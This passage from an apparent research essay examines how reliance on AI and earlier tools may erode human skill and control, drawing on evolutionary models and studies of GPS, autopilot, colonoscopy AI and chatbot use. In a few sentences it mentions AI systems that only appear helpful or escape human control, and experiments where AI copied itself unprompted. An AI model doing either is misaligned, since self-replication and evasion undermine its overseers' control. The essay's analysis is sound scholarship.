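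Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, those who check a system before restoring it and those who restore systems at random. If both kinds benefit equally from better AI, the checkers always do worse because only they bear the burden of checking. They gradually disappear, and so does the helpful behaviour they sustained. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only when enough people already do it. In the example where systems cannot restore themselves, selection favours helpful behaviour only if more than 55% of people check and never make a mistake. If they are right 90% of the time, more than 69% must check.

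The paper's result most relevant to human agency is that people could lose their influence over AI without any system resisting them, because nobody found it worthwhile to use that influence. The loss would then spread quickly through the AI systems. If people restored copies at random, and helping left a lineage with 5% fewer copies each cycle, a lineage that always helped would shrink by a factor of about 13 over 50 cycles, relative to one that never helped. Penalties cannot simply replace rewards, because harsh penalties and imperfect checks can favour systems that only appear helpful or that escape human control.

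But in the model, checking disappears because checkers have fewer descendants, which is a poor description of how an office decides what to buy. People can change their minds within a week, and societies already pay for many shared benefits through taxes. Just as councils employ inspectors to check restaurant kitchens for diners, an AI inspectorate could check systems for every planning office at once. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the model's result. The inspectors would still have to be able to judge a system's work without relying on that system.

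Lo and Zhao apply the same insurance argument to human skill in an appendix. Staying independent of AI makes people less productive in normal times but protects them when AI fails. Suppose independence lowers productivity by 30% and a human generation spans 25 AI cycles. If AI has a 1% chance of failing in each cycle, selection favours being independent about 74% of the time. If the chance is 0.2%, the figure drops to 16%. The more reliable AI is, the less capacity people keep for controlling it, which Lo and Zhao compare to gradual disempowerment. These figures rest on the extreme assumption that only independent people have children during a failure.

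### When both populations survive

Some helpful behaviour may not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at a steady rate of its own, that helpful AI activity speeds this up and self-directed activity slows it down, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they get, people need the helpful share of AI activity to exceed

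harm/(harm + benefit)

where harm and benefit are the effects of equal amounts of self-directed and helpful activity. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, people need more than a third of AI activity to be helpful.

Suppose a lineage in the earlier example can restore itself at 5% of human capacity, and AI can outgrow the human population without any human help. With perfect targeting, about 35% of copies help people, and both populations keep growing. With 90% accuracy, about 22% still help, but the human population eventually shrinks towards zero.

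If AI cannot restore itself at all and people's capacity for repairs depends on the size of the human population, AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction, even when AI is not helpful enough to let them prosper. As the human population falls, people can repair less, so each failure shrinks the AI population more. The harm from AI then diminishes and people can recover.

Chance can decide the outcome in intermediate cases. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions. In these simulations, AI could restore itself, and a larger human population could repair more. In 52% of them, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing after that. An early run of failures helped people by holding AI back while the human population grew.

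Nobody has measured the main quantities in the model, including how often a failure would wipe out every unrestored copy, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values. When people provided only restoration and AI could not restore itself, selection favoured enough helpful behaviour in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges they chose and are not probabilities of survival.

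Selection may also be too slow to matter. In simulations with 50 AI cycles per human generation, populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to get close to the favoured share. Laws, companies and the technology would change many times before then.

Another weakness is that Lo and Zhao assume a form for human population growth rather than deriving it from wages, food or anything else in an economy. Birth rates have fallen in many countries as people became richer, so population growth is a poor measure of whether AI serves people well. It is a worse measure of agency, because a large and growing population with no say over its affairs would count as successful coexistence.

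### Breeding AI or letting it run wild

Hendrycks predicts that selection will make the most influential AI systems selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Under competition, a firm that has gone months without correcting its AI system stops reviewing the system's work to save money. Firms also differ in the limits they set. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it tends to make more money and attract more imitators. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, counts it as selfish for an AI system to help people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well.

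This definition of selfishness is so broad that it often covers a system that takes over someone's job, even if the system does exactly what its owner asked. Evidence that a system is selfish in this sense is therefore not evidence that it is hostile. Hendrycks's prediction also depends on what buyers reward. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful lineages can outcompete others when people make up for what those lineages lose by helping.

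The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks domestication is a better comparison for AI than evolution in the wild. His *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?* argues that people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could select AI systems for similar traits even in a highly competitive market. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw a related distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines this.

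People who select AI systems as breeders select animals can still make mistakes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to find. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, but a million uses would produce about ten failures. Müller and colleagues also expect a trade-off between how useful a system is and how well people can control it, and a buyer sees the usefulness first. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, which they regard as a step towards the ecosystem scenario.

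They want people to keep full control over how AI systems reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026) reply in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. One possible measure could be Lo and Zhao's ratio of self-restoration to human restoration. A regulator could shut down part of a system in a test and record how much of it came back without human help.

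### Does dependence protect the weaker partner?

In a mutualism, two species benefit each other. Soybean plants feed sugar to bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria supply them with nitrogen. Bacteria that kept the sugar and supplied nothing would save energy, but the plant cuts off oxygen to parts of the root where it gets no nitrogen. This is targeting in Lo and Zhao's sense, and it works partly because the plant that rewards good bacteria gets the nitrogen itself. By contrast, when a planning office checks its AI system, most of the benefit goes to people outside the office. This comparison suggests that checking is more likely to last if the people who do it keep more of the gain, for example through contracts that pay a supplier only when its drafts survive appeal.

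Partners can also become so dependent that they merge. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria. They have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot leave. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) outlines a suggestion by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that people and AI might also come to function as a single evolutionary individual. According to the German news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, they noted that in many such transitions in the history of life, the partners lost autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms. A partner may survive because the larger whole needs it, yet have no choice about what the whole does.

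To become one individual, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on how they are organised; dependence alone would not be enough. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines children receiving copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices. The planning office can no longer work without AI, but it has no offspring, and a new office could buy a different system. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes the same point about whole societies, whose members can depend on each other completely without the society being able to reproduce. A weaker version of the idea would require only cultural group selection. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, takes Rainey and Hochberg to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations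 of culture and AI.

Domestication is a harder test because one partner controls the other's breeding. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, so they are thriving by the standard of Lo and Zhao's model, which counts population. Their usefulness protects the species but gives individual chickens no control over how they live. Working horses lost even that protection when tractors arrived. They were as strong as before, but farmers needed fewer of them and bred fewer.

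Boudry compares people to breeders, which is accurate for now because people decide which AI systems to fund, copy and switch off. People also have votes, property and the ability to foresee being replaced, all of which horses lacked when tractors arrived. The roles would reverse if AI systems and the firms that run them could grow without human workers or customers, and people had lost the skill or incentive to choose between systems.

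## What earlier tools did to human skill

People have handed mental work to tools for thousands of years, and we can use that history to check whether reliance erodes skill and whether people lose influence when it does. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) sorts tools by how much skill their users have once the tool is taken away. People who use a complementary tool come away with skill of their own. For example, a newcomer who has used a paper map to get around a city for a year can usually manage without it. A competitive tool makes its users more dependent and less able to do the task alone. Krakauer's main example is satellite navigation, which works out the route and gives the driver turn-by-turn directions.

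### A model of one person and one tool

Krakauer's model follows a person's unaided skill, s (Krakauer's word is competence), and her reliance, x, which here means the share of steps in a task that she hands to the tool. Both run from 0 to 1:

ds/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − s) − μxs

dx/dt = βaT(1 − x) − [α(1 − a) + ε]x

In the first equation, the user learns from the steps she does herself, at rate r, and forgets through the steps she hands over, at rate μ. Practice moves her skill towards a ceiling, τ. This ceiling is the tool's transparency, which Krakauer defines as the share of a tool's workings that a user can rebuild in her mind.

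In the second equation, a is the tool's availability, from 0 to 1, and T is the temptation to use it. T is close to 0 when her skill is well above 0.5 and close to 1 when her skill is well below 0.5. She takes up the tool at a rate set by β, and drops it when it is unavailable (α) or for other reasons (ε).

With a fully transparent tool, an availability of 0.6, and Krakauer's baseline values for the other constants, one person can settle at handing over about 1% of the steps and keep a skill of 0.99. Another person with the same tool can settle at handing over 78% and have a skill of 0.19. Both states are stable, so this is the same bistability as in the copying models, but within a single person.

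Which of the two she ends up in depends on what she knew before she got the tool. A beginner is fully tempted from the first day. In the model, she learns the task only if availability is below about 0.38, so that she often has to do many of the steps herself. A well-trained person is little tempted at first and keeps her skill until availability reaches about 0.87. Above that, even occasional use erodes her skill, which makes the tool more tempting, and she gradually becomes dependent too. She then recovers only if availability falls back below about 0.38. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before the calculator and programming before coding agents. As Krakauer acknowledges, no study has measured all these quantities together, and it isn't clear what an availability of 0.38 would mean for a phone.

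In the model, prior learning protects people from losing a skill only if the tool is fairly transparent. If transparency is too low, everyone loses the skill, including experts. Krakauer estimates a transparency of 0.93 for a map and 0.25 for satellite navigation.

This result is close to an assumption. In the first equation, practice moves a person's skill towards the device's ceiling of 0.25, so an expert with a skill of 0.9 who owned a satellite navigation device but never switched it on would get steadily worse by practising. Krakauer avoids this by starting everyone at or below the ceiling and leaving out people who never use tools. But the model still omits what people learn from streets, teachers and their own mistakes.

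### When the tool sets the goal

Krakauer divides a task into remembering things, carrying out operations, and deciding what to do and towards what end, and defines the agent as whoever does the deciding. Suppose a couple want to change their house but aren't sure how, and an AI system remembers the regulations and draws plans at least as well as they do. If it is also better at settling on a goal, they will finish sooner by letting it choose. Krakauer assumes that the deciding goes to whoever finishes soonest, so the tool becomes the agent and the couple carry out its plan. They can't easily take the role back, because they would have to hold the tool's whole model of the problem in their minds, and it is far too large.

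The temptation is real, but the model doesn't show that people will lose the role for good. People often keep a decision because it is theirs, even when someone else could make it faster. The model also treats the right goal as a fact to be discovered, but the couple may be unsure because they haven't yet decided what they care about. And they could reject a plan without understanding how the system produced it, just as a minister can reject an economist's advice. Krakauer lists published evidence for ten parts of the model, but not for the loss of this role.

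### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have measured how much skill people lose through disuse, with no tool involved, by training them, having them stop, and testing them again later. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 data points from 53 such studies. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without using the skill. A loss of that size would take an average trainee to about the 8th percentile of people who had just finished training.

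The one-year figure is shakier than its fame suggests. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, points out that half the data came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. The longest category has three data points. Nor did losses grow steadily with time. In the results that Tatel reproduces, they average 1.0 standard deviation after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because different studies used different tasks. (Tatel also quotes the one-year loss as 1.27.)

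A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06 for each month without use. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. But the analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgery or flying, and mental skills may fade faster. Krakauer fitted a curve to the 1998 results and got a half-life of about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* also reports greater losses on tasks that require more thought.

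Tatel found that accuracy lasted longer on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and when people had occasional chances to perform the task. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* estimated that beginners who had learned to stitch under a microscope kept 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors a year later. These beginners had stopped altogether, while many AI users still do part of the work, so the same rates would probably overstate how much skill those users lose.

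Relearning a skill also takes less time than learning it, according to Tatel's account of early experiments. In the early 1900s, a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another experimenter tested himself after 25 years without practice, and again after 50, when he was over 80. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether a population can give up AI. Quick relearning would help a planner who used to draft by hand, but not her younger colleagues who never learned to.

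All of this evidence is about individuals. It supports the copying models' assumption that skills fade without practice, but it can't show whether an employer would cut training as a result.

### Satellite navigation

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks. Those who had used GPS more over their lifetimes did worse when they had to find their own way. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had lost more spatial memory. The heavier users had not started out with a worse sense of direction, which is some evidence that GPS use caused the decline.

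However, thirteen people is a very small sample. If a study of that size found a correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.07 and 0.87. Krakauer rates this evidence as strong, which seems too high.

Most of the other evidence comes from comparing different people at one time. *How is GPS used?* lists several studies in which people who depended more on GPS had a poorer sense of direction, felt more anxious about finding their way, or were worse at learning the layout of a new place. But people who get lost easily have the most reason to use GPS, so this pattern would appear even if GPS harmed nobody. In a 2008 experiment, people guided by GPS learned less about the routes they travelled than people who used a map or had walked the same routes before. The experiment tested knowledge of those particular routes, so it doesn't show that people's general ability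 to navigate had declined.

None of these studies examined driving lessons, road signs or the supply of maps. A driver who can't find her way without a phone still has some influence, since she can choose between apps, ignore an instruction, or ask someone. The residents of Leonia lost some control over their streets to navigation apps, but that would have happened even if everyone had perfect spatial memory.

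### Calculators and the abacus

The evidence on calculators is the best for any tool here, and it is mostly reassuring. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews two meta-analyses that compared pupils taught with and without calculators. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington combined 54 in 2003. The figures below are differences between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the pupils taught with calculators did better.

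| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, without a calculator | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, with a calculator | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |

The first row is the most relevant to unaided skill, and it shows a small gain or no difference. The main exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten). In Hembree and Dessart's data, fourth graders who had used calculators did 0.15 standard deviations worse without them, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 44th. Similarly, in international tests in 2007, Year 5 pupils (also aged nine or ten) scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely, while Year 9 pupils scored higher.

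This fits only part of Krakauer's argument. The fourth-grade result is what we would expect if calculators did the most harm to children still learning to calculate. But a calculator is about as opaque as a tool can be, since hardly anyone who uses one could describe what its circuits do, and most pupils still learned arithmetic.

An English project called Calculator-Aware Number is even harder to reconcile with the rule that skill must come first. Its pupils had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them ways to break up numbers in their heads and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. In a follow-up study, they understood arithmetic better than a comparison group, were more fluent at it, and used calculators less often.

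So how teachers used the calculator seems to have mattered more than which came first. Almost all the pupils in these studies were in classes that still taught arithmetic, with calculators as a support. The results don't show what would happen if schools decided that calculators had made arithmetic lessons unnecessary. The studies were also short. In most of them, researchers tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended. In *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, an earlier version of the analysis, Ellington (2000) found too little data to draw conclusions about how well skills lasted.

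Calculators changed some institutions, such as the schools in the English project, which rewrote their lessons around them. There is no sign that people lost influence as a result. Someone who doubts a calculator's answer can check it on another manufacturer's calculator or on paper, and the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The abacus is the standard example of a tool that builds a skill people keep without it, since experts can calculate by just picturing the beads. In *Abacus Training Modulates the Neural Correlates of Exact and Approximate Calculations*, trained children were more accurate than untrained ones at exact addition, though no faster. Such comparisons can mislead if keener families choose the training, a problem that randomised trials avoid. In one such trial, reported in *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities and Modulates Their Relationships*,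 Wang, Geng and colleagues (2015) assigned 70 seven-year-olds to two hours of abacus training a week or to none, and tested them after one year and three years.

Krakauer reads the randomised trials of abacus training as showing real but limited benefits. The largest gains appeared after about three years, and a one-year classroom trial found no advantage over other ways of teaching. There is little other evidence. The review *Cognitive training using the abacus* found only eight studies that met its standards.

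Krakauer attributes the lasting skill to the abacus's transparency, but practice could also explain it. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* cites an early study in which children's skill at mental abacus depended mainly on how much they practised. Two hours a week for three years is about 300 hours, and few people spend that long learning to navigate from their satellite navigation device. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people equal practice with a transparent tool and an opaque one. Abacus training depends on an institution to run the classes, but these studies did not measure anyone's influence.

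### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots are closer to the planners than schoolchildren are, because they are trained professionals who supervise a machine that does most of the work and have to take over when it fails. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two ever practised with the automation fully off, and none still practised the older method of navigating by radio beacon.

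The pilots had lost little of their physical skill, and when they flew manually they mostly kept to the assigned course, height and speed. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
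| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot got through the whole navigation exercise without an error of this kind.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. But when an altimeter gave a false reading, five of the 16 didn't check it against the others in the cockpit, and 12 followed it far enough to leave their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. The equivalent in the planning office would be sensing that a draft was wrong but approving it anyway because you couldn't work out why.

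An experiment published in 1971 found the same difference between manual and mental skills in people who had not flown at all for four months. The pilots in the simulator were still flying about 600 hours a year, but with automation doing the navigation.

Attention may explain some of the difference between them. In the navigation exercise, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep their mental skills by following the automation closely, although people find it hard to concentrate on a machine that seldom fails. If they are right, a planner who worked through the reasons for each draft might keep more of her judgement than one who only signed it.

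The study had no comparison group of pilots who had worked without automation, and it did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't establish how much skill they had lost. Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest, so it isn't clear that such practice helps.

Aviation is one of the few cases in which institutions visibly changed too. Airlines and manufacturers rebuilt the pilot's job around supervising automation, and pilots stopped routinely navigating the old way. But regulators also responded to evidence of forgetting, for example by barring pilots from flying on instruments after six months of inactivity. Aviation is therefore a partial example of premise 2, and also an example of people noticing the problem and acting on it. Pilots kept the authority to switch the automation off, and Casner and colleagues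 didn't study whether pilots lost influence over how airlines were run.

### Internet search

*Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments. People remembered less of the information they expected to be able to look up later, but were better at remembering where to find it. Another experiment suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. In a test of how much words distracted them, people took an average of 0.82 seconds to respond to the name of a search engine after hard questions, compared with 0.64 seconds after easy ones.

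A team that repeated 21 well-known social science experiments couldn't reproduce the distraction result. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that the difference was in the same direction as before but well within what chance would produce (p = 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 with both rounds combined). *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop* makes clear that the experiment tested whether computers come to mind, not whether people remember less, though writers sometimes cite the failed replication as if the whole idea had failed.

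The claim about memory has held up somewhat better. The Hechinger Report describes later experiments in which people remembered more trivia when they did not expect to have their notes. In a 2021 study, people who searched for information online learned less than people who read the same information on a screen. Both results concern facts people had just encountered, so they do not show whether years of searching weaken memory in general. Remembering where to find a fact may also be a sensible substitute for remembering the fact itself.

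These experiments were too short to show anything about norms, schools or libraries. Search engines could also affect people's influence because whoever ranks the results affects what everyone reads, but that power doesn't depend on how much people remember.

### Writing

One of the oldest complaints of this kind is about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth offering writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on it instead of their own memory, and that they will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words again.

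Thamus was partly right. In the 1930s, the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of them illiterate, who composed epics thousands of lines long as they performed. Lord believed that singers lost this ability once they thought of a song as a fixed text to learn by heart. Most literate societies now have no similar tradition. But memory training continued after writing arrived. Roman students of public speaking learned to memorise a speech by imagining its parts placed around a building, and they could read about the method in handbooks. In India, reciters still pass on the Vedas by heart alongside written copies. Nobody measured ordinary people's memories before and after writing, so the size of the loss is unknown.

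Writing greatly expanded what people could learn. In Henrich's model, a skill declines when too few living people are good enough to copy. A written account makes that kind of decline less likely, because it lets someone learn from an expert who died centuries ago. Readers can also compare two accounts and notice that they disagree. In Krakauer's terms, writing seems to be complementary for knowledge, because people remember much of what they read, but competitive for composing and reciting from memory.

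The history of writing, unlike the experiments on search, covers enough time to include changes in institutions. Law, taxation, trade and schooling came to depend on documents, with mixed effects on people's influence. According to Roman tradition, ordinary citizens demanded written laws in the fifth century BC because magistrates had been applying unwritten ones as they pleased. But writing also helped rulers count, tax and conscript people. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that the main early function of writing was to help some people subjugate others.

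For most of the time since Plato wrote the *Phaedrus*, most people could not read. A farmer who had to put his mark on a contract depended on whoever read it to him. Institutions had begun to require a skill he had never been taught, and a good memory was no longer enough to protect him. Mass schooling eventually dealt with much of this, but that took more than two thousand years. People who cite the *Phaedrus* to show that such worries come to nothing usually leave out this period.

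### Which tools and alarms people remember

The tools that come to mind from history are mostly successes, because people keep using tools that work well. A tool that damaged its users badly enough would have fallen out of use, or the community that depended on it might have failed and left nobody to tell the story. This selection biases the familiar argument that people gave the same warnings about writing and calculators, and things turned out fine.

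Warnings about new tools that prove right are easily forgotten because they tend to become dull regulations, while those that come to nothing make good anecdotes. Hardly anyone quotes the researchers who warned in 1971 that pilots' mental skills fade within months, because rules about recent practice now reflect it. Suppose that 30 out of 100 warnings were right, and that people still repeat half of the wrong ones but only a tenth of the right ones. Someone who knew only the repeated warnings would know 35 wrong ones and 3 right ones, and would think that about 8% of all warnings were right instead of 30%.

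There is also a bias toward overstating the danger, because alarming findings attract attention before anyone has repeated them, as the first experiments on search did. McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* describes the publicity around "digital amnesia", the idea that devices are ruining our memories, as a case of someone creating a problem and then offering to solve it. So the true danger is not necessarily greater than the record suggests.

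A fairer test would choose its cases before looking at how they turned out. For example, historians could list every tool that took over a main task in a licensed profession between 1950 and 2000, including tools that were later abandoned. They would then record whether practitioners lost the skill, whether training courses dropped it, and whether the profession or its clients ended up with less say.

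Even a fair sample would have the same gap as the argument from specialisation. Employers, armies and tax offices still needed the people who had used calculators at school, so their experience doesn't show what happens when institutions no longer need people.

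## What AI use has done to skill and judgement so far

Hardly anyone has used a modern chatbot at work for much more than four years, so no study can yet show a loss of skill over fifteen years, the time the planning office took to lose its last skilled planners. Researchers have instead looked for early signs of such a loss, mostly by taking AI away from people and seeing how well they manage without it.

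### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. They examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

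In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so they could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

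Lack of practice is a poor explanation for such a quick fall, because the doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. If the doctors had lost attention rather than ability, they might recover quickly.

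The fall may also have had little to do with AI. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The patients changed too. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

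One of the study's less quoted results adds to the doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. In randomised trials, AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have got so much worse that the software made up only half of the loss, but it's also possible that the software did little or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

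*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
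|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. That range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the odds fell by 31%. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths.

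Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish loss may be temporary. On their account, it appears while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and fades once the AI is gone. That is plausible, but the Norwegian result has other possible explanations. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software, and some doctors found its sound disturbing, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of 17 months between their first and last stages could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

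A few other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite one that followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. The claim that AI is making doctors worse at their jobs therefore rests mostly on that study's data from three months in four clinics.

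### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

Experiments can rule out changes in patients or workload as explanations, but they tend to be short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults, who each solved a series of problems on a screen. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems.

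| Last three problems | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment they screened people with a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough that it could have been due to chance, although it was clear again in the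 reading experiment.

A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. Part of the gap probably comes from practice, because the people without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that patience also plays a part, because ordinary effort feels slow after a run of instant answers, which makes people more likely to ask for help next time. That would be a small version of premise 3 in one person. But participants earned the same whether or not they got the answers right, so they lost no money by giving up. People with an exam or a job at stake might have persisted.

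Everyone took the final test straight away, so the effect could have disappeared by the next morning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Three fraction problems are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Other studies have looked at real courses. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version of the assistant that guided students through the work reduced the harm but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework later did worse. These studies are closer to what the skill models assume, because the students were supposed to retain what they learned.

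Using AI at work can also reduce how much adults learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding than those who didn't, and on average they had not worked significantly faster.

### Slower learning and lost skill

In most of these experiments, people failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a study of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, 124 American graduates had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could request help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle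 earned 1 point, and participants lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another.

By the end, all three groups were much faster than at the start. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for those who never had AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This is the order one would expect if help slows learning, but the differences are weak, and the one between cheap help and none passes only a lenient statistical test. In the final stage, all three groups were about equally accurate, though the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI.

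In the planning office, lost skill would be easier to notice than slow learning. If AI makes experts forget, a council can see the decline in people it already knows and arrange some practice. But the experts stay as good as ever if AI only stops beginners from learning, so the office seems to work well until they retire.

Wu and colleagues also found that good work with AI is a misleading sign of skill. They predicted people's speed in the last stage from their speed in the middle one, and the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for everyone else. A manager who promoted trainees based on their AI-assisted drafts would make the same mistake.

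### Why practising with AI sometimes works

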